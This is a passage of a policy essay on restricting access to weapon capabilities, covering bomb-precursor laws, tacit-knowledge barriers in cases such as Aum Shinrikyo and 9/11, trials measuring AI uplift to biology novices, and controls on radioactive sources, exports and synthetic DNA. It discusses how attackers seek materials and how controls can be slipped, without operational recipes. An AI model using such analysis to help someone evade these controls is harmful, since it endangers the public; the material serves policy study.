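In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any information on the internet about bomb-making materials or methods. Read literally, the draft covered chemistry teachers and mining engineers as well as terrorists. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe the bill in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

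The law Congress passed in 1999 was much narrower. It makes giving someone instructions an offence only if the person giving them intends them to further a violent federal crime, or knows that the recipient plans to use them for one. This moved the law from a component restriction towards a combination control, since it requires both instructions and a criminal purpose. A chemistry teacher without that intent or knowledge doesn't break the law, but most of the information also remains available. In 2018 the National Academies committee still considered instructions easy to find, especially online.

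Kapoor and Narayanan compare this to the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which officials feared would help criminals communicate in secret. The government limited exports and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had succeeded, everyone would have lost those benefits just to inconvenience a few people.

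The National Academies committee left warning labels out of all its proposals, partly because some people would learn from a label that the product could be used to make a bomb.

### Repeat buyers and lone attackers

The methamphetamine trade's recovery may be a poor guide to how quickly a lone attacker would adapt. A drug producer buys precursors repeatedly and soon learns which suppliers still deliver. A shortage raises the price of the drug, so whoever finds a new source earns more. An attacker may buy only once, earns nothing from a shortage, and risks arrest with every enquiry.

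A market with many producers is also likely to find a new source sooner than a single attacker. Suppose 200 producers are looking for one, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of finding it in a given month. The chance that at least one succeeds within a month is 87 per cent, and that producer can sell to the others. A single attacker with the same monthly chance would have only an 11 per cent chance of success within a year.

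There are reasons to be less optimistic. An attacker needs far less material than a drug market and has to succeed only once, whereas a restriction on drugs does some good whenever it reduces supply. An attacker can also copy a method someone else has published. The IRA, which bombed targets for decades, could learn from experience much as drug producers do. The comparison therefore gives most hope of stopping people who act alone, without expert help, and least of stopping organisations that plan repeated attacks.

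It is also an inference from how the two kinds of buyer behave. None of the 26 drug studies included attackers, and the National Academies committee listed as an unanswered question how hard a precursor must be to get before a terrorist gives up on it.

### Years without a bombing

The committee noted in 2018 that the United States had not suffered a major vehicle bombing since the 1990s. The ammonium nitrate programme cannot be the reason, because it had never started, but fertiliser dealers had been running voluntary security programmes for years. Vehicle bombs exploded in Nashville in 2020 and Palm Springs in 2025, killing only the bombers.

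Europe restricted precursors and still had the attacks in Brussels and Manchester. Governments probably impose restrictions where they think the danger is greatest, and the number of people trying to build bombs probably varies by place and decade for reasons unrelated to the restrictions, so the comparison doesn't show that restrictions cause bombings.

As with hijackings and nuclear terrorism, a period without attacks is weak evidence of whether a moderately useful rule works, even within one country. Suppose a country would otherwise suffer one serious bombing every five years on average, and a restriction halves that rate. The chance of ten years without a bombing is about 37 per cent with the restriction and 14 per cent without it, so ten such years would favour the view that the restriction works by less than three to one. In California, by contrast, hospitals treated so many methamphetamine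 users that a halving was obvious within months.

Investigators can learn more from the plots that do occur. If a bomber settled for a weaker explosive or spent months looking for an ingredient, that is evidence that a restriction did some good even though the attack went ahead. A count of attacks misses this. The National Academies committee asked American agencies to collect verified laboratory data on the explosives in each incident and the precursors that investigators recovered, which would at least show when bomb-makers had switched materials.

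## Why having the parts is not having the capability

An attacker who has obtained every ingredient still has to make them work together. Premise 4 of the general argument is that some people who want to do harm can do this, but several well-resourced groups have had the parts and failed.

People who have all the parts may still lack tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. A recipe can tell a baker to knead dough until it is elastic, but only someone who has made a few loaves knows how that feels. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish three kinds: judgement that experts could write down but usually haven't, muscle memory, and know-how that exists only in the way a team works together.

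Small weaknesses matter more in a long procedure. Suppose ten steps all have to go right, and a beginner gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The whole procedure then works about 11 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step, it works about 35 per cent of the time, so a modest gain in skill roughly triples the chance of success. Beginners can repeat failed steps, but each repeat takes money and time and gives somebody another chance to notice. A group with enough money, time, secrecy and luck can therefore make up for some lack of skill.

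### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had most of these advantages. The cult had plenty of money, members with scientific training and several years before the police raided it. It worked on both biological and chemical weapons, but most of its attempts failed. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) examined its difficulties in *Aum Shinrikyo*. According to NTI, their research drew on interviews with important members, including some on death row.

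Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls Aum's biological programme the most extensive uncovered outside a government, but it failed. The chemical programme did better, producing the sarin that the cult released in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thought the two programmes required different kinds of skill. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (CNAS, 2011) quotes him as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas someone with the right training in chemistry can "follow the recipe".

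Even the chemical programme achieved less than one might expect given the cult's resources. The Tokyo attack killed 13 people by the usual count and injured many more, whereas the truck attack in Nice killed 86.

Aum is only one case, and an odd one, so a better-run group might achieve more with the same money. Bleek also concludes that repeated failure did not deter the cult. A group that can fail for years without getting caught has time to find something that works, as Aum eventually did.

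The attack and other events of the time led several prominent Americans to predict that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisits those forecasts roughly 25 years after Aum was active, and nothing on that scale had happened by then. This may be because the task is difficult, but it may also be because few people have tried. Bleek counts only two known efforts outside governments to make and spread anthrax or airborne biological weapons: Aum's programme and the anthrax letters of 2001.

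### Two years of coordination

The 9/11 hijackers mainly needed a skill that flight schools teach, but the plot still took about two years to coordinate. In January 2000 al-Qaeda sent two men to the United States to train as pilots. According to the 9/11 Commission, they spoke poor English, did badly in their lessons and soon gave up. By then al-Qaeda had recruited three of the four men who would fly the planes. These three had lived in Hamburg and were more at ease in the West. The fourth, whom al-Qaeda found later, already had a pilot's licence.

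The plotters also had to keep their secret, and they were lucky. In August 2001, staff at a Minnesota flight school became suspicious of a student, Zacarias Moussaoui, who had links to al-Qaeda, and immigration officers arrested him. One of the plot's coordinators later told interrogators that al-Qaeda's leaders might have cancelled the attacks if they had heard about the arrest.

Al-Qaeda needed much less science than Aum because its attack largely redirected existing aircraft. Boeing's engineers had already solved the hard technical problems, and the hijackers only had to learn to steer the planes. Premise 4 is therefore easier to satisfy when attackers take over a dangerous machine than when they have to build a weapon.

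### The Nth Country Experiment

Physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons once designed one on paper. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, describes how the Livermore laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the United States, set up the test in 1964. It hired physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and asked them to produce a credible weapon design using only public information and computer support. The "Nth country" was whichever country might build a bomb next.

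The work took three person-years. According to the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003), the two physicists who produced the design learned that a bomb built to it would have been about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In a passage the Archive quotes, they wrote that they considered the design credible without a test but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing.

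Two reviewers, Eby and Germain, were less satisfied. The laboratory's calculations, which used computer codes the young physicists did not have, disagreed in some respects with the physicists' results. The Nuclear Museum notes that the published critique is heavily redacted, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the disagreement was.

The experiment is good evidence that keeping designs secret was already a weak barrier by the 1960s. It also shows that general training in physics could substitute for weapons experience at the design stage. But the participants had doctorates, salaries and a technical library, and did not have to hide. They also had no plutonium and built nothing, so they never faced the difficulty of getting fissile material or the practical work that would follow.

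### Skill as the main barrier

The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that weapons programmes usually get into trouble in the practical work. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) challenges the common belief that knowledge of biological weapons passes easily from one group to another. She studied past programmes, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, and found that collecting the right information and expertise did not guarantee a weapon.

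In her later book of the same name, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) treats the way the work is organised as part of the problem. She describes the development of biological weapons as slow, difficult and expensive, and says it rarely achieves the expected results however much a programme spends. On her account, much depends on how scientists learn from one another, and secrecy makes that harder because people who cannot talk freely about their mistakes are more likely to repeat them. George Mason University (2024) summarises her as saying that even a thorough knowledge of the civilian uses of biological agents does not easily translate into weapons expertise.

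Governments, however, generally want reliable weapons that soldiers can store and use when needed. A terrorist might settle for much less, so a state programme's disappointing results do not show that a cruder attack would fail. But terrorists also have less money, fewer specialists and more reason to hide. The historical record supports her claim that information alone is not enough, but it does not show how much skill the least demanding attack would take.

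Jia and colleagues at SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They group skills by how long a novice needs to learn them. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision or weeks without it. Carrying out a whole procedure in order, or recognising common failures, takes weeks to months. Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. In their view, calling all of these skills "tacit knowledge" therefore makes the barrier to misuse look higher than it is.

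They also point out that those basic skills are common. American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in which teams engineer biological systems. These numbers show that many people can do laboratory work, but not that such work would be enough to make a weapon. That second claim is hard to check in public because a full demonstration would be dangerous.

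People who lack a skill can also buy a product or service that replaces it, which turns the skill into another component. Kits reduce some laboratory procedures to a few steps, companies make DNA to order, and contract laboratories run experiments for customers. Automation could go further by using robots for work that requires manual skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested eight AI models on practical biology tasks, including writing instructions for a laboratory robot, and compared them with 175 hours of work by human experts. The models matched or exceeded the experts' performance.

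Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that new tools, including AI, create new problems that take new expertise to solve. For example, a beginner may not know why a laboratory robot has stopped working. The disagreement is partly about whether AI can provide that expertise too. Researchers have tested this by giving some people AI models and others only the internet.

### Plans on paper

In most of these studies, people write a plan or answer questions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The institute listed no comparable trial for the six other developers it examined.

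Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, say that Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift, but consider the groups of participants in such trials extremely small. Their own study had 57 participants. Ten had no scientific background and completed several written tasks, some with AI and some without. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and usually did one long task, either with AI or without it. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the most involved problems.

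Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with an expert comparison, they also did better than experts who had only the internet. The AI models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices did not know how to get the best from the models or when to trust them.

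The blog post *Novice Uplift?* objects that the multiplier makes the result sound larger than it was, because accuracy rose only from about 5 per cent to 17 per cent. That is fair, and someone who gets 17 per cent of the answers right will not complete a long project by relying on them. But the questions were very hard, as the experts' scores show, so the low figure does not mean that the AI's help was trivial.

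The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has also studied people without relevant expertise. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that their odds of writing a feasible protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for a virology task were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. AISI also checked in a laboratory that selected AI-written protocols could work.

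An odds ratio of 4.7 in favour of the AI group does not mean that its members were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 10 per cent of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, the same ratio would imply that 34 per cent of the AI group had done so. If half of the internet group had succeeded, it would imply 82 per cent of the AI group.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another planning trial, which compared novices using a version of the company's Beam model with novices using a competing model, Kimi K3. The trial was small, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Because both groups used an AI model, the comparison could help Reflection judge how much risk Beam would add to what was already available, but not how much either model improved on what novices could do without AI. Reflection also warns that the trial did not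 measure tacit knowledge, practical skill or access to materials.

### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which Los Alamos National Laboratory gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a harmless, hands-on, three-day task with bacteria. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four with AI and three without it had finished.

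With groups this small, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least that large in the AI group's favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which made the groups harder to compare. The observations may be more useful than the comparison. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk kept telling volunteers to press a red button that their machines didn't have.

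*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial, which took place in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants worked on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had an equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques.

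The trial mainly measured how many people completed the three central tasks. Before it began, the researchers had assumed completion rates to decide how many participants they needed, and a separate group of biology experts and skilled forecasters had predicted them.

| Share completing the three central tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
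| Experts' and forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five of the 76 novices without AI completed the whole sequence, as did four of the 77 with it, so the trial showed no sign that AI helped. But with so few successes, it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

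The partial results were more favourable to AI. In the task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the longer tasks, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the AI group. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

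The group without AI is just as relevant to premise 4. More than half of its members grew cells without a teacher, although the researchers had expected this to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor. About one in 15 completed all three central tasks. These results support Jia and colleagues' view that novices can pick up basic skills quickly. But the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not require anyone to combine the tasks into one project. An attacker would have to obtain a laboratory and materials, do the work without those simplifications and combine the tasks, all without attracting attention.

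A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, says the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. The same article says the trial may have understated what AI can do, partly because many participants may have been slow to learn how to get the most from the models. For example, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image. Uploading one might have helped them find out what had gone wrong, though the article says it would take more data to know. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it.

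Together, the studies of novices suggest that AI helps more with analysis on a computer than with physical work in a laboratory. A review of this research, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), draws the same contrast.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) complicates the Massachusetts trial's apparent finding that tacit knowledge was the barrier. This later analysis examined participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the AI models, concentrating on one of the central tasks. That task began with a choice that people could make on a computer, before touching any equipment.

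In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who asked for materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 finished the task, so most of the failures appeared to have happened at the laboratory bench. But the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones, or the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate in the practical stage may have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29), rather than 21 per cent (12 of 56).

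The models had often given incorrect advice at this stage, and novices could not tell. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, and they expect that future trials could find more uplift. The 41 per cent figure may be too high, because people who chose correctly on the computer may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, if bad advice was part of the barrier in 2025, better advice can lower it even if novices' manual skills do not improve.

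UK AISI's tests support the same conclusion. By late 2025 every leading model it tested was better than human experts at answering questions about experiments that had gone wrong, and the best scored almost 90 per cent higher. The institute also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship in the cell-growing task. Where the relationship does appear, the reason may only be that more determined people ask more questions.

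People who already have laboratory skills could benefit more from AI than novices could. OpenAI worked with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio to have GPT-5 improve a benign laboratory procedure over several rounds of real experiments. According to METR's article, trials of how AI helps teams of experts will be much harder to run, because researchers would have to recruit such teams and define success for work nobody has done before. The best evidence therefore concerns complete novices, who are probably not the people most likely to succeed.

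### What the developers conclude

AI companies have to judge the risk of each model without waiting for an eight-week trial, and they have become more worried. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific background to develop weapons. In June of that year, Fortune (2025) reported, OpenAI warned that its coming models might soon give novices such help. OpenAI describes the models it had at that time as approaching its "High" threshold for biological capability.

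By August 2026 Anthropic had concluded that its model Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning capabilities the person could not find anywhere else. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It does not think the model can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, though it holds this view "with some uncertainty".

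These judgements do not contradict the Massachusetts trial, because the trial tested models more than a year older, and its participants had almost no laboratory experience. But "meaningfully help" is a weaker claim than "enable". Someone's chances of success could improve considerably with a model's help and still be low, as the arithmetic of a ten-step procedure shows. Anthropic's distinction also makes Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument more convincing for new weapons than for known ones.

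Computer attacks differ because both the planning and the execution happen on a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model's cyber capability as "Critical", a first for a model the company has released. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A novice using such a model does not need to learn the missing skill, because the model can do the skilled work.

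## Controls that look for combinations

An attacker who can get the necessary skill from a contract laboratory or an AI model faces one fewer obstacle. This makes combination controls, which are rules triggered when the same person or group acquires several components, more important. They already exist for radioactive materials, chemicals, exports and synthetic DNA, and most ordinary users hardly notice them.

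### Limits on total quantity

Hospitals use radioactive materials to treat cancer, and factories use them to find flaws in welds. A terrorist could scatter the same materials with an ordinary explosive, making a dirty bomb. According to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), the harm beyond the explosion would probably come mainly from panic, the cost of decontamination and the closure of the area.

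The danger depends on how much radioactive material one person has, so the International Atomic Energy Agency ranks quantities in five categories and considers the top three dangerous. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shares licensing with most states. Licensees must record each sale of a category 1 or 2 source in a national database by the end of the next business day.

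This is the simplest combination control, because the components are all alike and only the total matters, but someone has to track it. The database leaves out category 3, the smallest of the dangerous quantities. The NRC proposed adding category 3 in 2008 but decided against it, as the title of its *No NSTS expansion at this time* indicates.

GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports that the licensing controls were effective in two of three covert tests. In a later test, GAO's investigators bought category 3 material from two sellers. The NRC points out that a third attempt failed and that the public was never in danger.

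GAO wanted sellers to confirm every category 3 licence with the regulator before a sale. NRC staff drafted a rule requiring this in 2022, but the commissioners tied 2–2 in March 2024, and the agency dropped the rule the next month, according to the Federal Register (2024). Two years later, the NRC had not changed its position.

Caputo, one of the commissioners who voted against the rule, gave written reasons in *Comments of Commissioner Caputo on SECY-22-0112*. The rule would have affected more than 4,000 licensees at a net cost of $23.1 million, and nobody had quantified any gain in security. Caputo also cited a staff assessment that the threat had not changed significantly between 1975 and 2017, and regarded GAO's findings as isolated lapses in applying sound rules.

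According to the NRC, GAO assumed in 2019 that a large dirty bomb could cause up to $30 billion in damage and clean-up costs, and about 1,500 deaths from the evacuation. At $30 billion, the rule would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of one such attack by about 1 in 1,300 over the period covered by its $23.1 million cost. A bomb with less material might do less damage. If the damage were $3 billion, the rule would have to lower the chance by about 1 in 130.

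According to HSToday, the NRC objected that GAO had considered only the consequences of an attack, not threat or vulnerability. The objection is fair, since nobody has ever set off a dirty bomb and there is no rate of attacks to work from. But a benefit that nobody has quantified may still be large, and the NRC's argument also rests on a guess about how often people will attempt one of these attacks.

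Quantity limits don't stop people who already have lawful access. In April 2019, police in Arizona arrested a technician who had stolen three radiography devices from his workplace and, according to a court filing, meant to release their radioactive material at a shopping mall. Licensees vet such employees and must repeat the check every ten years. NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection* (2026), a proposal from April, would end the repeat checks because none since 2013 had led a licensee to withdraw anyone's access. The repeat checks seem to find little, though we can't tell from that record whether they deter anyone.

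### Reports from sellers

A shopkeeper can notice warning signs that a list of chemicals can't include, such as a customer who can't explain what a product is for. European law therefore requires sellers of explosive precursors to report suspicious transactions. American sellers often do so voluntarily.

In February 2011 a chemical supplier told the FBI about an order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Lubbock, Texas. The freight company that was supposed to hold the delivery had doubts of its own and called the police. Neither company knew what else Aldawsari had bought. FBI agents found that he already had other ingredients for a bomb, a journal about planning an attack, and emails listing possible targets. A jury convicted him in 2012, and a judge sentenced him to life in prison.

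The same order from a university laboratory would have looked ordinary. His order was dangerous because of his other purchases, which the sellers' reports gave the FBI a reason to examine.

Norway's security police received a similar report in late 2010, when the customs service gave them a list of people who had ordered from a chemicals supplier in Poland. Anders Breivik was on it for a purchase worth about 120 kroner. He also had gun licences and later rented a farm, which gave him an excuse to buy fertiliser. The security police had not followed up his name by 22 July 2011, when he killed 77 people with a bomb and guns. An official inquiry concluded that better working methods could have brought him to their attention, but it declined to say that the police could have prevented the attacks.

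The purchase in Norway was so small that an officer who looked only at the order would have had good reason to dismiss it. Breivik's order would have merited attention alongside his farm and guns, but no one had connected the three.

### Exports and intended use

Export officials have long kept lists of sensitive goods, and buyers have looked for goods that fall just outside them. Since the early 1990s the United States has also required a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows or has reason to know that the buyer wants them for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for missiles. The European Union has a similar rule. Officials call these catch-all controls. Much of premise 3 doesn't apply to them, because nobody has to foresee which item a buyer will want.

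Use and destination also matter for goods that are on a list. In 2003 Asher Karni, a businessman in South Africa, arranged to buy 200 electrical switches from an American manufacturer. These switches are used in hospital machines that break up kidney stones, but can also be used in nuclear weapons. An exporter could send them to South Africa for medical use without a licence, but needed one to send them to Pakistan, where Karni's customer was.

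The paperwork named a hospital in Soweto, although 200 switches were far more than a hospital would need. An informant had also told American officials where the switches were really going. The manufacturer cooperated with investigators and sent disabled switches, which Karni forwarded to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty and went to prison.

The product had a medical use and South Africa was an acceptable destination, so a clerk who knew only the item and the address would have had little reason to stop the sale. But a rule about intentions needs evidence of them, and much of the evidence in this case came from a tip. An exporter who asks no questions may have none, so the American rule also counts what the exporter had reason to know.

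### Orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order DNA by sending a company the sequence they want. After scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, private companies began to develop screening software for voluntary use, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Screeners consider the sequence and the customer together, because a stretch of DNA from a dangerous virus is a normal order for a vaccine laboratory but alarming from a stranger with no laboratory.

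On 5 November 2026 the White House made screening a condition of federal research money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the main terms, which take full effect in October 2027. Anyone with federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA, or a benchtop machine that makes it, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must:

- verify who their customers are;
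- screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

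The policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, which limits its use against terrorists, since they are unlikely to have federal grants. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, recounts what several biosecurity experts told the journal *Science* about new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but was unsure whether NIST would get the money for it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hoped the policy would lead companies to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins objected that synthesis is only one way to make a dangerous pathogen, which means that synthetic DNA is not a bottleneck component.

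The screening software seems to be improving. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) found that two of four programs performed robustly in a difficult test with AI-redesigned sequences, and that upgrades improved the other two.

Only Congress can extend the duty to every American supplier. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). According to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, the bill would set fines of up to $750,000 and require suppliers to support a way of detecting danger across separate orders while protecting customers' privacy. In June, GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), from scientists and former White House officials, called for mandatory screening. In mid-November, NTI was still urging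 Congress to merge the Senate bill with one from the House and pass the result.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes screening efforts outside the United States, in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. It suggests that American rules may spread screening without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. The European Commission has included screening in its biotechnology proposal, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group.

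### Warnings in separate offices

All of these controls need someone who can see several components at once. A seller knows about an order, a licensing office knows about a permit, and the police may know about the person. They have to share their records before anyone can connect them, and they need a rule for what counts as suspicious because there will be too many records to read in full.

The 9/11 Commission found that before September 2001, American agencies had information about several parts of the hijacking plot, but it was spread across separate offices. In January 2000 the CIA tracked two al-Qaeda members, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur. Both men then came to the United States and failed as student pilots. The CIA knew that Mihdhar had an American visa, and by March it had a report that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not get them onto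 a watchlist until late August 2001. An FBI office then began to look for them without much urgency, and nobody told the FAA. Both men flew on Flight 77 under their own names.

In the summer of 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix was worried by the number of suspicious people taking flying lessons in Arizona. He thought Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. In July he sent a memo to headquarters and the New York office that suggested contacting the schools and collecting information on students' visas. No manager at headquarters saw the memo before the attacks.

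A month later, agents in Minneapolis wanted to search the belongings of Zacarias Moussaoui, the flight student whose arrest might have led al-Qaeda to cancel the plot. Headquarters told them they lacked legal grounds. The agents had not seen the Phoenix memo. CIA officials briefed their director on the case under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but the director saw no link to al-Qaeda at the time.

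Anyone who already knows about the hijackings can arrange these facts into a warning. In a 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued that American analysts had failed to pick out the true signals among many that pointed elsewhere. Officials faced a similar problem in the summer of 2001, when they were receiving many threat reports, most of which seemed to concern targets overseas, and many harmless foreigners were learning to fly. Even the Phoenix agent was thinking more of a bomb on a plane than of a suicide pilot. The 9/11 Commission did not believe that acting on his memo would have uncovered the plot, though it might have made the FBI take Moussaoui more seriously.

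This objection is stronger against the Phoenix memo than against the failure to find Mihdhar and Hazmi. The FBI would have had to investigate a great many students to test the agent's theory. Looking for two named men whom the CIA had already connected with al-Qaeda required no theory about flight schools, and their names were in airline records. The 9/11 Commission thought a larger, different search might have found them, but only with both skill and luck.

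### Fifty plotters among 50 million buyers

Instead of depending on luck, a government could try using a computer to search everyone's purchases for dangerous combinations. This is difficult because plotters are so rare.

In this invented example, 50 million people buy goods that could go into a bomb, and 50 of them are plotters. A test catches 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else, which is far better than any real test is likely to be. It flags about 50 plotters and about 50,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in 1,000 is a plotter.

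The test is still informative. It raises the chance that a given person is a plotter from one in a million to one in a thousand. The trouble is the starting point, and there are several ways to improve on it:

| Whom the test covers | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 million buyers | 50 | 50,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All buyers, then a second check on those flagged | 45 | 500 | 1 in 12 |
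| 50,000 buyers of one scarce product, including 10 plotters | 10 | 50 | 1 in 6 |
| 10,000 people whom sellers or neighbours have reported, including 10 plotters | 10 | 10 | 1 in 2 |

The second check in the table catches 90 per cent of the remaining plotters and clears 99 per cent of the innocent. It does so well because its errors are independent of the first test's. A real second check might repeat the first test's mistakes. If the computer flags a farmer for buying fertiliser and fuel, a second check for large stocks of fertiliser and fuel will flag the same farmer. A visit from someone who knows farming would be a better second check.

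Narrowing the population has a different drawback. In the table, testing only buyers of the scarce product misses the 40 plotters who bought something else. Human tips also miss people, and they reflect the prejudices of whoever makes them. But a tip can contain information that no purchase record has, as it did in the Karni case.

The harm done by 50,000 false alarms depends on how officials respond to them. Spending two hours on each would take about 55 full-time staff a year, which a large country could afford. A phone call to ask what the fertiliser is for would annoy people. Fifty thousand police raids would be intolerable, and someone would probably get killed in one of them. The same calculation applies to AI companies that screen users for dangerous requests.

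The best-known argument against such searches is *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), which Jeff Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper wrote for the Cato Institute. They compare terrorism with credit-card fraud, which is common enough for a computer to learn its patterns, and where a false alarm costs the card company little. Terrorist attacks are few and differ from one another, so there is no reliable pattern to learn, and a false alarm puts an innocent person under investigation. On this view, the 99 per cent figure in the example has no basis, because there are too few plotters to test it on.

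Jonas and Harper want investigators to use data by starting with a known suspect and following the links outward, for example to people who share an address or a phone number. Mihdhar and Hazmi are among their main examples.

Jensen, Rattigan and Blau had already answered the false-alarm argument in *Information Awareness* (2003). They objected that critics assumed a crude system that judges each person once and in isolation. In their computer simulation, a system that worked in stages and took account of connections between people did substantially better on both accuracy and privacy.

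This does more to solve the problem of arithmetic than the lack of past cases. The simulation's designers decided how its plotters behaved, which a real agency would have to find out. The gain from using connections also depends on plotters being connected to one another, so it would be much smaller against a man like Breivik, who worked alone, than against a team of 19 hijackers.

### Watching everyone

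A government that watches more people and activities misses fewer combinations. Bostrom describes an extreme version, the "High-tech Panopticon", as a way of surviving a discovery as dangerous as the household nuclear bomb he imagines. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record in all directions. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police.

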